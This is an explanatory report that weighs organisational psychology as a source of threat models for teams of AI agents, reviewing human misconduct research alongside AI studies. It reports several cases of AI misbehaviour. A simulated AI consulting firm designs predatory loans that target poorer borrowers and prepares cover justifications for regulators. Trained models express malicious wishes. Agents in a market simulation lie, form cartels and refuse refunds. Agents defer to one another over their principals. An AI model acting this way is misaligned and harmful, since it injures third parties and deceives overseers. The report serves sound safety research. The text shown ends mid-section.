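# Is organisational psychology a productive source of threat models for multi-agent AI?

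## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Companies have begun to run language models in groups. One model takes a task from a user, divides it, and passes the parts to other models, which search, calculate, write code and report back. To anticipate harm from these groups, safety researchers need hypotheses about how it could happen. One possible source is organisational psychology, the study of how roles, superiors, peers and norms shape what people do at work. This report also uses the term for research on misconduct in companies. Researchers disagree about whether the field is a good source of such hypotheses.

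One case illustrates the disagreement. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, simulated a consulting firm with language models. The models played managers, specialists (in cost analysis, for instance) and interns (who searched the web), and they emailed each other. A fictional bank asked the firm to help it raise its profit on consumer loans by 25% within 18 months. According to the request, the bank's most profitable customers were often lower-income households and certain minority communities, who extended their loans, refinanced them and paid late fees. The bank also wanted a strategy it could defend against claims of predatory lending.

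The team's plan targeted zip codes where households earned less than $45,000, offered loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and used financial-education events to find customers. Some agents had raised ethical concerns, which the plan addressed with a file of business justifications to show to regulators. When a single agent received the same request, it refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed transparent fees and financial education instead. The scenario has a human precedent. Countrywide Financial, an American mortgage lender, agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

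There are several possible explanations for the difference. Each agent may have seen too small a piece of the task to notice the harm. Training may have made the model helpful, including to the other agents. Or each agent may have left the objection to another. In people this is called diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to feel less answerable because others are present. Shen and colleagues raise all three explanations, and a later section weighs them. These guesses come from different starting points. Somebody with a diagram of the system would think of the small pieces, somebody who knew the training would think of helpfulness, and a social psychologist would think of diffusion of responsibility. The question is which of these starting points deserves a researcher's time.

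### Agents, roles and wiring

In this report, an agent is a language model that has a task and tools and acts over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", the software around it. The model writes out an action, the scaffolding carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share an environment.

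Shen and colleagues write a multi-agent system as a triple (M, E, P). M is the set of models, E is the set of links along which one agent can message another, and P is the set of role prompts, which tell agents what positions they hold. One of their examples makes a model the feedback manager of a clinic and adds the instruction "Ensure the clinic gets 4 stars or above." A role prompt often includes a goal as well as a title, so an experimenter who swaps one role for another may be changing both.

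The same notation makes clear what an agent has to go on. At step t, agent i produces its output from its context alone:

o(i, t) = m_i( c(i, t−1) )

Here m_i is the model and c is its context, which holds the agent's own earlier outputs and the messages it has received. If a colleague objects to a plan in an email to someone else and nobody forwards it, the objection never enters agent i's context. In the consulting firm, the members of M were copies of one model, and the manager and the intern differed only in their prompts, contacts and tools.

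System architecture is how tasks, information, permissions and review are divided among the agents. Reid and colleagues list the features that distinguish architectures: who can communicate with whom, whether the agents share one goal or hold separate ones, how and how often they exchange information, what each can do and see, and whether they remember earlier work. A training incentive is what the developer rewarded the model for during training, and so what the model tends to pursue in any role. This difference matters in practice because a system's operator can rewrite a role prompt in a minute and change the links between agents in an afternoon, but another company usually controls the training.

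When Reid and colleagues write that agents "plan", they mean that the outputs would count as planning if a human had produced them, and they do not claim that the underlying process is the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) opens with a similar caveat. The caveat separates behaviour from mechanism, the causal process that produces the behaviour. "The agent approved the plan without comment" describes behaviour, which anyone can check in the log, while "the agent felt less responsible" is a claim about mechanism. Explaining a machine by human motives or feelings in this way, without evidence that it has them, is anthropomorphism.

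### A threat model, filled in

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. NIST, the American standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of, for example, an application or a system. According to Infosec Institute's *What is threat modeling?*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute names three components: an abstraction of the system, profiles of potential attackers with their goals and methods, and a catalogue of threats.

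The loan case fits this only loosely, because nobody broke into anything. The closest thing to an attacker is the client. Shen and colleagues accordingly define their threat models by what the user controls. One kind of user writes only the task, and another can also rewrite the agents' prompts and rearrange the organisation. Here, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause which harm, by what route and under what conditions. To be usable, it also needs an observable sign, so that a test can provide evidence against it, and a countermeasure. The table fills in these six parts for the loan case, assuming that the division of the task caused the harm.

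| Part | Entry for the loan case |
|---|---|
| Actor | A client who writes the request and controls nothing else |
| Condition | The manager agent splits the request into subtasks and leaves the limits on fair lending out of them |
| Route | Specialists each solve a harmless-looking part, such as revenue by customer segment, and the agent that writes the proposal joins the parts |
| Harm | Poorer borrowers stay in debt longer and pay more in fees |
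| Observable sign | Agents that hold one part do not mention the borrowers' interests, while the same model does mention them when it holds the whole request |
| Countermeasure | Give every agent the full request and the limits, and let an agent that sees the whole plan stop it |

If diffusion of responsibility is the better explanation, the actor, the route and the harm stay the same, but the other entries change. The condition becomes the presence of other agents who might object. The sign is that even an agent that can see the whole request objects less often when its prompt mentions a colleague who will review the plan. The countermeasure is to make one agent answerable for the result. If trained helpfulness is the cause, the test is whether a model that refuses a user's request will accept the same request from another agent, and the remedy may be for the developer to train the model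 to refuse such requests from other agents too.

The three explanations of the same harmful plan lead to different experiments and fixes. Copying the lending rules into every subtask should help a lot if the agents had lost sight of the rules, but only a little if they knew the rules and deferred to each other. All three explanations could be partly right. A researcher who writes down only the harm ("teams of agents may give unethical advice") has not yet chosen among them and has nothing to test beyond what was already observed.

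A filled-in threat model does not settle how much anyone should worry. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a specific way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences are. The dispute over organisational psychology is mainly about finding failure modes.

### Two uses of an analogy

Taking a hypothesis about AI agents from research on people is reasoning by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the argument a simple form: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, and therefore T has Q or something like it. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, and the known differences are called the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that the source has and the target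 may or may not have.

If a human consulting firm is the source and the team of agents is the target, the positive analogy includes titles, divided work, messages and a report that no single member wrote alone. The negative analogy includes many differences, such as that the agents draw no salary, fear no dismissal and have no career to protect. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) adds that language-model agents have no bodies and that their development contains no genuine human experience. Diffusion of responsibility belongs to the neutral analogy. It is a finding about people, and the researcher wants to find out whether it transfers, that is, whether it also holds for groups of agents.

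An analogy of this kind can suggest a hypothesis worth testing. It can also support a hypothesis by giving a reason to believe it before any test. Bartha notes that these two uses are not always cleanly separate, and that "plausible" can mean either "somewhat probable" or only "worth taking seriously". They still call for different standards. Because people in firms and AI agents differ in so many known ways, "people in firms do this, therefore agents do it" is a weak argument, but the analogy may still suggest something worth testing.

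A good illustration is the test case from physics in Nyrup's *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*. In 1928 George Gamow proposed treating the atomic nucleus as a small drop of water held together by surface tension. His predictions of binding energies were reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements, and his attempt to repair the model ran into a theoretical paradox. Other physicists took it up anyway, and in 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch adapted it to explain nuclear fission. Physicists could use the analogy without believing that nuclei and water drops obey the same physics. It gave them a way of calculating that they already understood, so it took less work to try than a new model built from nothing.

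Nyrup's decision model, which appears in *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, shows why the probability of a hypothesis does not settle whether to pursue it. In simplified form:

EU = p·V₁ + (1 − p)·V₀ − C

EU is the expected value of pursuing the hypothesis, p is the probability that it is true, and C is the cost in time and resources. V₁ is the average worth of the belief the researcher ends up with if the hypothesis is true, and V₀ is the same if it is false, with mistaken beliefs counted as losses. In an invented example, a hypothesis has a one in ten chance of being true, finding out that it is true is worth 100, finding out that it is false is worth 5, and the tests cost 8. The expected value is 10 + 4.5 − 8 = 6.5, so the hypothesis is worth pursuing even though it is probably false. If the tests often seemed to confirm the hypothesis when it was false, V₀ might drop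 to −10. With p unchanged, the expected value would then be 10 − 9 − 8 = −7.

The same sum shows the harm an unhelpful analogy can do. The most obvious loss is C, the experiments that lead nowhere and crowd out others. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops this idea of deciding what to pursue in science by weighing benefits against losses. False confidence is worse, since it can leave a system with a safeguard against the wrong cause. *Disanalogy as a failure of Deidealization* includes the old example of Percival Lowell, who read the grooves on Mars as artificial canals. Tests of AI agents carry a particular risk of this because language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about offices. A test full of managers and interns may draw out office-like text whether or not the same thing would happen in a system without those titles.

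Missed threats are the hardest harm to notice because no failed experiment reveals them. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists thought the lines in an element's spectrum were like the tones of a tuning fork. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comparison led them to look for groups of lines with the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, which limited what they found. The correct explanation came only with quantum theory. A researcher who thinks of agents as employees could similarly overlook failures that don't occur in offices. Reasoning from how agents are trained and connected carries the same risk, because a system diagram is also a simplification, and researchers who trust it will tend to look for failures in the components and connections it shows.

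### What "productive" will mean, and who disagrees

Here, a source of threat models is productive if its hypotheses are specific, true, new and useful for prevention. A hypothesis is specific if it states a condition and a sign that could fail to appear. It is true if the behaviour it predicts occurs for the reason it gives. It is new if researchers did not already have it from another source or from common sense, and useful if it points to a change that makes the harm less likely. This standard is stricter than the ordinary one for an analogy. Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025) requires that the inferences be consistent, that they not contradict what is known about the target and, where there is a goal, that they bear on it. An inference can meet all these requirements without being new. A separate section covers how to measure the four qualities.

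There are three competing positions. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) advocate using organisational behaviour, the study of people in organisations, as a framework for agent safety, though they grant that human and agent mechanisms differ. Opponents of this approach would start from training incentives and system architecture, and they regard the comparison with employees as misleading anthropomorphism. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, sort the dangers of anthropomorphism into five classes, including errors of knowledge. An intermediate position borrows the structure of human institutions without the psychology. For example, *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a writing system in which one agent checks facts against the sources and another judges the argument without access to them.

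## What research on human group misconduct claims, and how well it has held up

Threat models taken from organisational psychology rely on findings about people, and those findings vary widely in quality. Psychologists have repeated some of the experiments for decades, while some well-known theories are based on only one or two historical cases. Researchers can also agree on how people behave but disagree about why.

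### Leaving it to others

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had watched and that none had called the police. Many commentators blamed the indifference of city life, but two psychologists suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed three reasons why a person might do less to help when others are present. The duty to help is shared, so each person feels less pressure to act. The blame for doing nothing is shared too. And someone who cannot see what the others are doing may assume that one of them has already called for help. A person can make this last mistake without feeling any less responsible.

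To test the idea, they put students alone in small rooms and told them they were joining a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what the other listeners were doing. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

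The victim's chances are a separate question. If n bystanders decide independently, and each helps with probability P, the probability that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

With the percentages above, this gives 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the time the voice cut out, the number of bystanders had made up for each one's reluctance to help. But larger groups took longer to help. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time and a group of five would not have helped at all.

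Later studies mostly confirmed the effect on individuals. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a fairly modest amount.

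The bystander effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous. The British Psychological Society gives figures from an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, in which participants saw a man become aggressive towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting beside someone who refused to get involved. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

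In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. These results contradict the popular belief that a crowd makes help unlikely, but not the laboratory finding, because the footage cannot show whether each person would have been more willing to act alone. Other researchers have questioned the original newspaper account of the Genovese murder.

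The evidence that diffusion of responsibility causes the behaviour is weaker than the evidence that the behaviour occurs. Darley and Latané gave participants a checklist of thoughts they might have had during the seizure, and the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants who knew others were listening said this had not affected what they did. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these participants were still undecided about whether to respond, rather than indifferent.

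People can be wrong about their own reasons, so these answers do not rule out diffusion of responsibility. But direct measurements of felt responsibility can show very small changes. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, 806 people in Spain imagined being the only witness to an assault and 752 imagined there were other witnesses. The average rating of the witness's responsibility fell from 5.45 to 5.14. Participants' stated willingness to call the police or help the victim did not differ reliably between the groups.

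The bystander effect may be weaker in workplaces, because Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when bystanders were not strangers to each other, and colleagues usually know each other. Barleben and O'Mahony also describe experiments by Mark Levine and others in which Manchester United supporters saw a jogger fall. The supporters helped him more often when he wore their team's shirt than when he wore a rival's. When the researchers first asked them to think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped a jogger in the rival's shirt about as often as one in their own team's. Whether people help can therefore depend on their relationships as well as on how many of them are present.

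### Following orders

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* breaks obedience, in the psychological sense, into four steps: a legitimate authority makes a demand, the person perceives the demand as immoral, experiences a conflict, and resolves it by complying. An employee who follows an instruction and sees nothing wrong with it is not obedient in this sense.

Stanley Milgram ran the standard experiments on obedience at Yale and nearby in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers that they would be teachers in a study of memory and punishment. Whenever the "learner", an actor, made a mistake, an experimenter told the volunteer to give him a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the baseline version, the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the end.

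Milgram's famous result comes from only one of 23 versions of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% did so, but the differences between versions are more informative than this average.

| Version of the experiment | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the words | 37 of 40 |
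| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chose the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

Few people gave the strongest shocks when they could choose the level themselves, so a desire to hurt others is a poor explanation. Almost everyone continued when their part was indirect. This version is probably the closest to office work, where people who contribute to a harmful act often perform only one step of it.

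Milgram designed the versions of his obedience experiment one at a time, and most pairs of versions differ in more than one way or involve few volunteers. Haslam and colleagues therefore analysed them together. Eight factors reliably affected obedience, including whether the experimenter gave direct instructions, had legitimate authority and stayed in the room, and whether other teachers pressed the volunteer to disobey.

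Newer experiments support the general finding but not every detail. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in a teaching collection on replication, describes a partial replication with more ethical safeguards. Obedience was close to Milgram's, but watching another person refuse did not reduce it. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist who uses real shocks, reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed her.

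Psychologists disagree much more about why people obey. Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of the authority and give up responsibility for what they do. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that he had no independent evidence of this change, and that his theory could not explain why other volunteers in the same situation refused. Caspar has since provided some of the missing evidence. Her volunteers felt less responsible when they obeyed than when they chose freely, and their empathy for the victim's pain was also lower. Orders can therefore change how people feel, but her results don't show that this change made them obey.

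A rival theory, engaged followership, holds that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose. Two later studies of the Yale archive challenge it. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews that 91 of the volunteers gave right after the experiment. According to the British Psychological Society, they found little sign of engaged followership, and most of the volunteers doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy recoded 136 recorded sessions and found, as Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, that people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure. Some, for example, skipped announcing the voltage. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), this matters because the main theories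 assume that obedient volunteers were willingly taking part in an orderly scientific study.

Researchers disagree about whether the volunteers were fooled. A reanalysis described in Scientific American found that the volunteers overwhelmingly told Milgram afterwards that they had believed the shocks were real. Its supporters add that people who knew the shocks were fake would have had no reason to get so upset. The conflict with Hollander and Turowetz may come partly from differences in the questions asked, since a person can believe a shock is real but doubt that it does serious harm.

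*Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that Milgram showed how situations influence behaviour, but argues that he selected and framed his results to tell a darker story about human nature. That seems fair. The experiments are good evidence of the conditions under which people comply, but much poorer evidence of what happens in their minds.

### Agreeing with each other

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced his theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). The theory describes a close-knit group that is cut off from outside advice, under stress, and led by someone who makes his preference known. Members value agreement and keep their doubts to themselves. Each then mistakes the others' silence for support, and they pressure anyone who objects to stop. As a result, the group considers few alternatives and makes no plan for failure. Janis's best-known example is the decision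 by President Kennedy and his advisers to back the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within days.

Janis looked for signs of groupthink in decisions he already knew had gone badly, which made the signs easy to find but makes it hard to tell whether successful groups show them too. Experiments have only partly supported the theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leader pushed a view. How close-knit the group was made no difference, although Janis had treated closeness as the main cause. Later experiments have not consistently supported the role of closeness either, and few have tested the whole sequence of causes and effects that Janis proposed. A leader who announces a preference too early may well do harm, but that is a much narrower claim than Janis's theory.

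Experiments on lying provide better evidence that groups can behave worse than individuals. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) had people play a dice game in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about one time in six, but the pairs reported matches about five times as often, and 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. Blatant lying became less common when the researchers changed the payments so that the players no longer benefited equally.

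Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig (2018) found in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* that people lied more when reporting as members of a group that could chat than when reporting alone. This happened whether or not a lie benefited the other members, so shared profit was not the only reason. The messages contained more arguments for lying than for honesty, and afterwards people thought that the norm of honesty was weaker and that fewer others followed it. Because the arguments were in the chat, the researchers could observe part of the mechanism. The stakes were small, though, and the lies took money only from the experimenter's budget, so the result is weaker evidence about groups whose lies would injure somebody.

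### How bad practice becomes ordinary

Some misconduct happens without anyone deciding to do wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights. According to Vaughan, each time they noticed something the design had not predicted, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded that conclusion in the official review. When they next saw similar damage, it fell within what they had already accepted, and the limit of what they accepted moved a little further with each flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She stressed that the people involved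 were mostly following their organisation's rules and did not think they were taking a reckless gamble.

She used a second term, structural secrecy, for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing what others know. Specialists understand one part of the work, and reports become shorter and more confident as they pass upwards. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not hear about the objection. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Because structural secrecy concerns how information travels, it depends less on human motives than the other theories here do.

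Vaughan's account draws on a large archive and many interviews, and it explains the Challenger decision in convincing detail. But one disaster cannot show how often the process occurs, or how often organisations accept small deviations and come to no harm. The official investigation of the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights and that managers had similarly come to treat this as routine. However, Vaughan contributed to that investigation, so it was not a fully independent test of her account.

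Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand applied similar reasoning to deliberate wrongdoing in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), which describes three processes that reinforce each other. In institutionalisation, someone commits a corrupt act, perhaps with a manager's permission, and because it works, others repeat it until it becomes routine. In rationalisation, people excuse such acts by saying "everyone does it" or "nobody was really hurt". In socialisation, newcomers begin with small favours or compromises and move on to more serious acts, by which point refusing would mean admitting that their earlier behaviour was wrong.

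Ashforth and Anand put this theory together from earlier research and known scandals, and did not test it on new data. Parts of it have experimental support. In a 2015 paper on the "slippery slope", David Welsh and others found that people cheated more when the temptation grew in small steps than when it arrived all at once. Testing the whole process would require observing an organisation from the first corrupt act onwards, which few organisations would allow.

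Albert Bandura argued that people usually avoid harmful acts because they would condemn themselves afterwards. He called the ways they switch off this self-condemnation moral disengagement. He listed eight, including calling the act by a milder name, blaming the victim, ignoring the consequences, and placing the responsibility on a superior or on the group. Placing it on a superior resembles Milgram's explanation of obedience, and placing it on the group is diffusion of responsibility.

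In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had participants set the level of shocks for people who made poor decisions. Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for setting the level, and also when they had overheard someone describe the recipients in dehumanising terms. Celia Moore and others (2012) similarly found that employees who agreed more with such excuses behaved less ethically at work, including according to their supervisors and colleagues.

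Such a correlation doesn't show whether the excuse came before or after the act. Experiments can help by changing the situation, but the effects are often small. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* measured how much people diffused responsibility in four bullying scenarios. They did this most when the rest of the group went along with the bullying. The differences from the other scenarios ranged from 0.14 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the scenarios were about schools rather than workplaces.

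### Targets, character and culture

Targets are the simplest of these causes to study, because an experimenter can set one. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had participants make words from sets of letters and then report their own scores. Some were given a specific target, and others were only told to do their best. People who missed their target were more likely to overstate their score than people with no target, even when reaching the target earned no money. Those who narrowly missed were the most likely to overstate.

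The Wells Fargo case fits the finding. In 2016 American authorities fined the bank $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. Defenders of goal setting, including the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, reply that critics rely too heavily on such anecdotes and overlook the strong evidence that goals improve performance. Both claims can be true, since the same target can make people work harder and lie about the result.

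The effect of a target may also depend on the organisation around it. In *Under Pressure*, Cavicchini, Ferraro and Samila predict that a culture of performance pressure leads to more misconduct, especially in decentralised organisations. They expect the link to be weaker in more formal organisations. Somebody designing an organisation could change both how decentralised and how formal it is.

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño have made the broadest comparison of causes, using more than 30 years of research. They divide the causes into the person, the moral issue and the organisation, nicknamed bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels. *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, an early version of their meta-analysis, links more ethical choices to several personal traits, including more developed moral reasoning, a belief that one controls what happens in one's life, and a weaker tendency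 to manipulate others. People who were more satisfied with their jobs also made more ethical choices.

The moral issue mattered too, as people were less likely to choose the unethical option when the harm was large, likely or close to them, or when others agreed that it was wrong. Unethical choices were more common in organisations with a climate of self-interest. Once the researchers took other factors into account, having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but enforcing it did. No single kind of cause was enough to explain the choices, so a theory based only on the group leaves out a good deal.

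Most of the underlying studies are correlational, and many used surveys or imagined situations, in which people may describe themselves as more principled than they are. The researchers unexpectedly found that several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do. They suggested that unethical acts may often be impulsive, and that earlier theories had put too much weight on deliberate calculation.

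"Culture" is the least precise of these causes. In *Toxic Corporate Culture*, van Rooij and Fine (2018) note that culture is widely agreed to matter in corporate crime, but that far less is known about how to assess or change it. Ross and Arnold (2026), in *Rethinking Organizational Ethical Culture*, still find the concept of ethical culture unclear, partly because researchers do not specify whether they mean individuals, teams or whole companies. *Ethical Culture in Organizations*, a review of the research, recommends validated measures, studies that follow organisations over time, and data about groups. A survey of individual employees cannot easily show that a group has a culture that causes misconduct.

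### Which claims are safe to borrow

The table sorts these claims by how strong the evidence for them is in people. "Well supported" means controlled experiments have found the behaviour and later work broadly agrees. "Disputed" means there is real evidence for the claim, but researchers disagree about the cause or meaning. "Weak" covers theories that did poorly in tests or that nobody has properly tested as a whole.

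| Standing | Claim about people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Individuals are less likely to act when others could act instead | Modest effect, smaller in danger and among people who know each other |
| Well supported | Many people carry out harmful instructions from a legitimate authority who is present | Artificial setting, and uncertainty about what volunteers believed |
| Well supported | People lie more for money in groups or pairs than alone | Small stakes and no visible victim |
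| Well supported | People who miss a target overstate their results | Fewer tests than the claims above, mostly in laboratories |
| Disputed | A weaker feeling of responsibility causes inaction and obedience | Few direct measurements, with mixed results |
| Disputed | Moral disengagement causes misconduct | Excuses may follow the act |
| Disputed | An organisation's culture causes misconduct | Unclear concept and little group-level data |
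| Weak | Close-knit groups make bad decisions through groupthink | Experiments do not consistently support closeness as a cause |
| Weak | Organisations generally drift into danger through normalised deviance and structural secrecy | Detailed evidence from very few cases |
| Weak | Corruption spreads through institutionalisation, rationalisation and socialisation | Little testing of the whole process |

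The well-supported claims are mostly about what people do under certain conditions, while several of the disputed ones are about what people feel. The claim that fewer agents object when another agent could object has a well-tested human counterpart. The claim that they object less because they feel less responsible relies on an explanation that is disputed even for humans, and it is a further question whether a language model can feel responsible.

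A hypothesis that is weakly supported by research on people could still be true of AI agents. Structural secrecy, for example, could turn out to be common in multi-agent systems, and developers can test for it far more easily than Vaughan could because they can read every message.

Borrowing a finding can also add errors that the original research did not contain. For example, Darley and Latané's figures on the bystander effect do not support the conclusion that a plan is less safe with five reviewers than with one, because five reluctant bystanders were together about as likely to help as one willing bystander. Their calculation assumed that the five decided independently, and a designer would need to check that assumption before adding reviewers.

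## The case for drawing threat models from organisational psychology

Supporters of organisational psychology argue that it can help safety researchers decide where to look first for threats. Psychologists and sociologists have spent decades finding out when people at work follow bad orders, hide mistakes or keep their doubts to themselves. A safety researcher can borrow a hypothesis from them with little effort, often along with a tested experimental design. Supporters can make this case without claiming that agents have feelings or careers. Luo and colleagues, whose Workerville experiments come in a later section, accept that human and agent mechanisms differ.

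Four arguments support drawing threat models from organisational psychology. AI models learn from human writing, so they may act as people do. Developers arrange agents much as companies arrange staff. Public records and case studies describe real organisations in more detail than a test designer would invent. Researchers who studied misconduct have often studied remedies too.

### Characters learned from human writing

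Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out a detailed version of the imitation argument in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In the paper's account, a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training. Representing what a character in a novel believes and wants helps it predict what the character will say next, so it learns to simulate a great many characters. In later training, the developer rewards the kinds of answers it wants. This refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

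On this account, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have given that answer. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect.

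Researchers studying the internal activity of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also found a pattern that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the Assistant in human terms is productive, even if it is a mistake to reason about the underlying model that way. If they are right, a prompt that casts an agent as a junior analyst with a demanding boss may draw on what the model has read about people in that position.

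That is still some way from the findings of organisational psychology. A model learns from what people write about offices, which includes novels, news stories and complaints as well as research. The popular belief that nobody in a crowd helps is much more extreme than the evidence supports, so a model that imitated it could show a stronger bystander effect than people do. A model can also imitate fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it went on to name paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories. An agent in the role of compliance officer may behave partly like a compliance officer and partly like a fictional AI, and no study of employees covers that combination.

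The main reply to the imitation argument is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, such as code that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Programs trained this way have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that much more of this training could make models less like characters. They cite mixed evidence on whether later training teaches anything new. One study found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. In working with the models, they did not notice their account predicting behaviour less well during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

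Some human-looking misconduct has turned out to come from particular training. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because of subagent training, in which a model learns to do work that another agent assigns.

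A supporter of the persona account could answer that the training had turned the Assistant into a ruthless trader, which is the kind of change the account predicts. That may be true, but the developer found the remedy by looking at the training. Research on price-fixing among executives could have suggested testing for cartels, but not which part of the training to remove. Imitation is therefore a fair reason to test hypotheses from research on people, but a weak reason to believe them beforehand.

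### Teams built like departments

The argument from structure does not depend on models resembling people. If a manager receives only summaries, details can get lost whether the manager is a person or a program. Developers build teams in which a manager agent works from the other agents' reports. *EAIR* (2026), which studies agents in businesses, looks for risks where work passes between agents, such as in handoffs, approvals and delegation, because an organisation's rules can get lost there.

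*Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (Kürtz, 2026) combines psychological theories with the views of security managers into a model of why employees act securely or insecurely. Its factors include motivation, knowledge, formal role, workplace culture, rules, how easy the secure option is to use, and the pressures of the moment. Kürtz matches several of these factors to parts of an AI agent. An employee's role corresponds to the agent's prompt, and culture corresponds to the training that gives the agent its values, or to the agent's work with other agents.

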